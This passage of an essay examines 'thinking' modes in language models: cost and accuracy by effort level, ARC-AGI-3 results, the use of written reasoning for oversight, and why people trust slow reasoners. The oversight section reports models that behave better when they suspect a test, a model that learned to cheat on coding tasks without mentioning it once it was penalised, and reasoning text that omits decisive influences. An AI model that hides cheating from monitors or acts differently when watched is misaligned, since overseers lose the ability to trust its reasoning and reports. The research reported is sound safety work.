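Thinking multiplies the cost by about 34 in every row, because the price per token cancels out of the ratio. But the amounts differ so much that an answer from Haiku 5.5 with 10,000 tokens of thinking now costs about as much as a short direct answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

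In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Other estimates are lower, such as the five- to tenfold annual fall in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

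Falling costs weaken the case for a fast mode. Thinking is worth paying for when

g × V > c

where g is the increase in the chance of a right answer, V is what a right answer is worth, and c is the extra cost. If a right answer is worth $1 and thinking costs an extra 15 cents, it has to raise the chance of success by more than 15 percentage points. After a 13-fold fall, the extra cost is about 1.2 cents, and an improvement of a little over one point is enough. At that price, a business might as well leave thinking on for most questions.

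In practice, many customers move to better models that cost more to run instead of holding the score constant. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20 per cent more per task than Fable 5 at maximum effort. The price per output token had not changed, but Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

Cheaper tokens don't remove the delay before a model answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a wait of 3 seconds at low effort and 200 seconds at maximum effort before the model's answer begins. (OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra.) Someone on the phone to a customer can't wait more than three minutes for a reply.

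Companies also sell speed separately from thinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a "fast mode" makes the model up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. This setting changes how quickly tokens arrive, so the model can still write a long chain of thought in fast mode.

### Accuracy at low and high effort

Laboratories also say that thinking improves results. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic listed mathematics, physics, following instructions and coding among the tasks that benefited. The gains tend to shrink as effort rises. On a broad set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at maximum. Going from high to maximum added two points and raised the average time per task from 8 to 19 minutes.

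Results for the same model show how much the benefit can depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two set-ups. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost of each run.

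| Effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The information the model could carry from one turn to the next affected its score far more than how long it thought on each turn. When it could carry over only notes, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, but effort made almost no difference when the model kept its earlier reasoning, partly because the score could hardly rise any further.

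When only its notes were kept, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model without a thinking phase works things out in its visible notes, while a model at low effort does some of that work in hidden reasoning, which this set-up discards.

The costs are also surprising given the calculation for Claude. In the set-up that kept earlier reasoning, each increase in effort made the run cheaper, probably because better plans need fewer moves. So a fast mode reliably saves money on single answers, but not on long tasks, where a hasty move can lead to many more moves. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the more familiar pattern on the mixed tasks in its September 2026 tests, where costs rose from $0.82 per task at low effort to $3.26 at maximum effort.

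A company needs measurements like these to choose an effort setting, but not a theory of human reasoning. The psychology would matter if it predicted which tasks benefit from more reasoning. It has only partly done so, since more reasoning did not reliably remove the biases that System 2 is supposed to correct.

### Written reasoning as a means of oversight

If a model writes out its steps, people can check them before acting on its answer. The Anthropic spokesperson told Brodsky that visible reasoning gives users insight into how Claude reaches its conclusions. Abraham Daniels of IBM said in the same article that this would be particularly important in regulated industries, but that the model itself is "still a black box".

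OpenAI put written reasoning to a further use in December 2024, with a training method called deliberative alignment. It blamed unsafe answers partly on the fact that models had to respond instantly, without time to think through borderline requests. Earlier safety training had mostly given models examples of good and bad answers, from which they had to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules themselves:

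1. The developers give a model a user's request together with the relevant safety rules. The model writes a chain of thought that discusses the rules, followed by an answer.
2. A second model that has the rules scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted.
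4. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge with access to the rules approves. The judge does not see the chain of thought.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who runs an adult website uses a simple letter-substitution code to ask how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping with crimes and refuses. OpenAI reported that its o1 models, which it trained to reason this way, were harder to trick than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

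In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the method to discourage covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the trained models wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this made the models behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test.

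Training a model to write about rules also makes its writing weaker evidence of how it reached an answer, because it may cite a rule whether or not the rule determined that answer. In another OpenAI experiment from 2025, a monitor that read a model's chain of thought caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

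Outsiders may also be unable to read the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the ARC games came from runs that preserved reasoning ARC Prize could not see. The notes ARC Prize could see were in the model's own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize worked out that this entry listed changes to two coloured mechanisms in the planned order. A supervisor checking thousands of such notes would need a program to translate them.

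Oversight requires a model's text to contain the reasoning behind its answer, whether or not the model thinks as people do. Experiments with planted hints show that the text sometimes leaves out an influence that decided the answer. The comparison with people even weakens the case for relying on the text, because Wason and Evans's participants also gave sensible reasons that had not produced their choices.

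### Why people trust slow thinkers

Visible reasoning may also make users more confident in a product. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) ran 13 studies of how fast and slow reasoners are judged. Eleven used a total of 3,066 people and two used ChatGPT models. Participants read short descriptions of people solving complex reasoning problems. One person "follows their intuition" and spends little time or effort, while another "reflects deeply" and spends a lot of time and effort. The descriptions also gave the person's past accuracy as very high or very low, or left it out. Participants then rated the person from 0 to 10, in most studies on how good they were at reasoning, how smart they were and whether the participant would follow their advice.

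People rated the slow reasoner higher at every level of accuracy. The difference was largest when the description didn't mention accuracy, but it remained in a study that described both reasoners as 95 per cent accurate. It also appeared among participants in France and India.

In one study, participants bet on who would solve a problem and won a £1 bonus if the person they picked did. The highly accurate slow reasoner attracted 76.8 per cent of the bets and the highly accurate fast reasoner 21.6 per cent. The study described accuracy only in words, so some participants may have assumed that the slow reasoner was a little more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, betting on the slow one did not lower the chance of winning the bonus. The bets therefore show which reasoner people favoured, but not how much they would pay for slow thinking.

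People seem to have this preference without needing much thought. Participants still showed it when they had about six seconds to read and rate each description, and when they also had to remember a pattern of crosses. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 rated the same descriptions, and their ratings differed from people's by an average of only 0.62 and 0.44 points, respectively. De Neys and Raoelison think the models probably learned the preference from human text.

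If the same preference applies to AI, a product that displays "thinking" before its answer would seem more reliable than one that gives the same answer at once. The effect could be large, because the preference was strongest when people had no information about accuracy, and users often don't know how accurate a model is on their kind of question. De Neys and Raoelison warn that human and AI advisers could exploit this preference by presenting their recommendations as the result of deliberation, regardless of quality.

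However, all the descriptions were of people, and no participant saw an AI system answer or think. De Neys and Raoelison also expect the preference to disappear for trivial questions. Someone who has to think hard about 5 + 5 seems less able, and a model that displays a minute of thinking about it might seem so too. For matters of taste or feeling, people may prefer a quick answer.

The studies also do not show why any company displays reasoning. A company might do so to help users find mistakes, to make a long wait easier to bear, or to make the product seem more intelligent, and the display would look much the same in each case. According to Brodsky, the Anthropic spokesperson named trust as one consideration, saying that users generally trust outputs more when they can see the chain of thought and that the aim was "appropriate levels of trust". A company could test whether it had achieved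 that aim by measuring how much users trust right and wrong answers, with and without the reasoning. If the reasoning raised trust in both equally, it would be persuading users without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Of these reasons, only trust depends on what people believe about thinking rather than on how thinking works, so it could outlast dual-process theory. Psychologists have found that people who solve reasoning problems correctly often have the right answer immediately, but most people still prefer someone who reasons slowly.

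### A list of abilities to build

The distinction also gave researchers a way to describe what language models lacked. Bengio used System 2 as a heading for missing abilities in a 2019 lecture, and Yao et al. and Karpathy later used it for search and planning. A list of missing abilities is useful even if the theory behind it is wrong, because researchers can test each ability separately.

The list's influence on what laboratories built is harder to establish. Noam Brown compared o1's reasoning to System 2, but an engineer could have learned from Brown's poker program that longer searches help, without reading any psychology. The resulting reasoning models also didn't need the new network designs Bengio had proposed.

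Other lists don't use the two systems. ARC Prize divides what its games test into exploring, building a model of the surroundings, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Before the games came out, it expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people to solve them. But GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and with earlier reasoning kept, needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize could find out that its expectation was wrong because it had measured a vague ability by counting actions.

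The fast and slow distinction may also have narrowed the search for ways to improve models. If System 1 makes the mistakes, the natural remedy is more System 2, which for a language model means longer chains of thought. De Neys's research on people suggests putting as much work into improving first answers as into lengthening the reasoning. Laboratories have done some of this, for instance by training models to give directly the answers that a slower procedure found, but the popular version of the theory gives no particular reason to try it.

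### What the language costs, and a defence of it

Words such as "thinking" and "System 2" encourage users to expect human strengths. Someone who has thought about a factual question for several minutes and still doesn't know the answer will often admit it, but a model may not. One Artificial Analysis test looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. At maximum effort, the rate was 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A user who takes "thought for three minutes" as a sign of care would be wrong to assume that the model had noticed the gaps in its knowledge.

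The words also encourage users to expect human errors. A manager who knows that people sell shares too late because they hate losses may watch for the same mistake in a model, but the models in Kraishan's experiment showed the opposite tendency. Someone who thinks of a direct answer as a hasty guess may pay for reasoning that a strong model doesn't need for simple arithmetic. A user relying on the analogy would also have no reason to expect that a little reasoning could be worse than none, as it was for GPT-6 Astra in the ARC games with notes only.

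A defender of the fast and slow terms can reply that a metaphor may guide design without explaining how the model works. An engineer who reads that people answer first and sometimes check afterwards may add a checking step to a program and measure whether errors fall. If they do, the step is worth keeping even if psychologists later abandon the theory that inspired it. Kahneman similarly defended his two systems as fictions that help readers follow the argument, and Booch and colleagues called their comparison a very loose parallel.

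This is a good defence of the metaphor in a laboratory, where engineers can test an idea and drop it if it fails. It is a weaker defence of using the same words in a product, because few customers run experiments and the qualifications in a research paper rarely appear in a product's menus. Brodsky's article shows how easily such qualifications get lost. Anthropic's launch announcement only compared Claude's design with the way people use a single brain, but the spokesperson in Brodsky's article said the approach was based on how the brain works. The evidence Anthropic published at the launch consisted of test scores, which support the claim that extended thinking improves results but not the claim about the brain.

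Labels such as "low" and "high" effort are less misleading, since they mainly describe an amount. Customers still can't tell from them when more effort will help. To show that, a company would have to publish results by type of task and effort setting, as ARC Prize did for its games.
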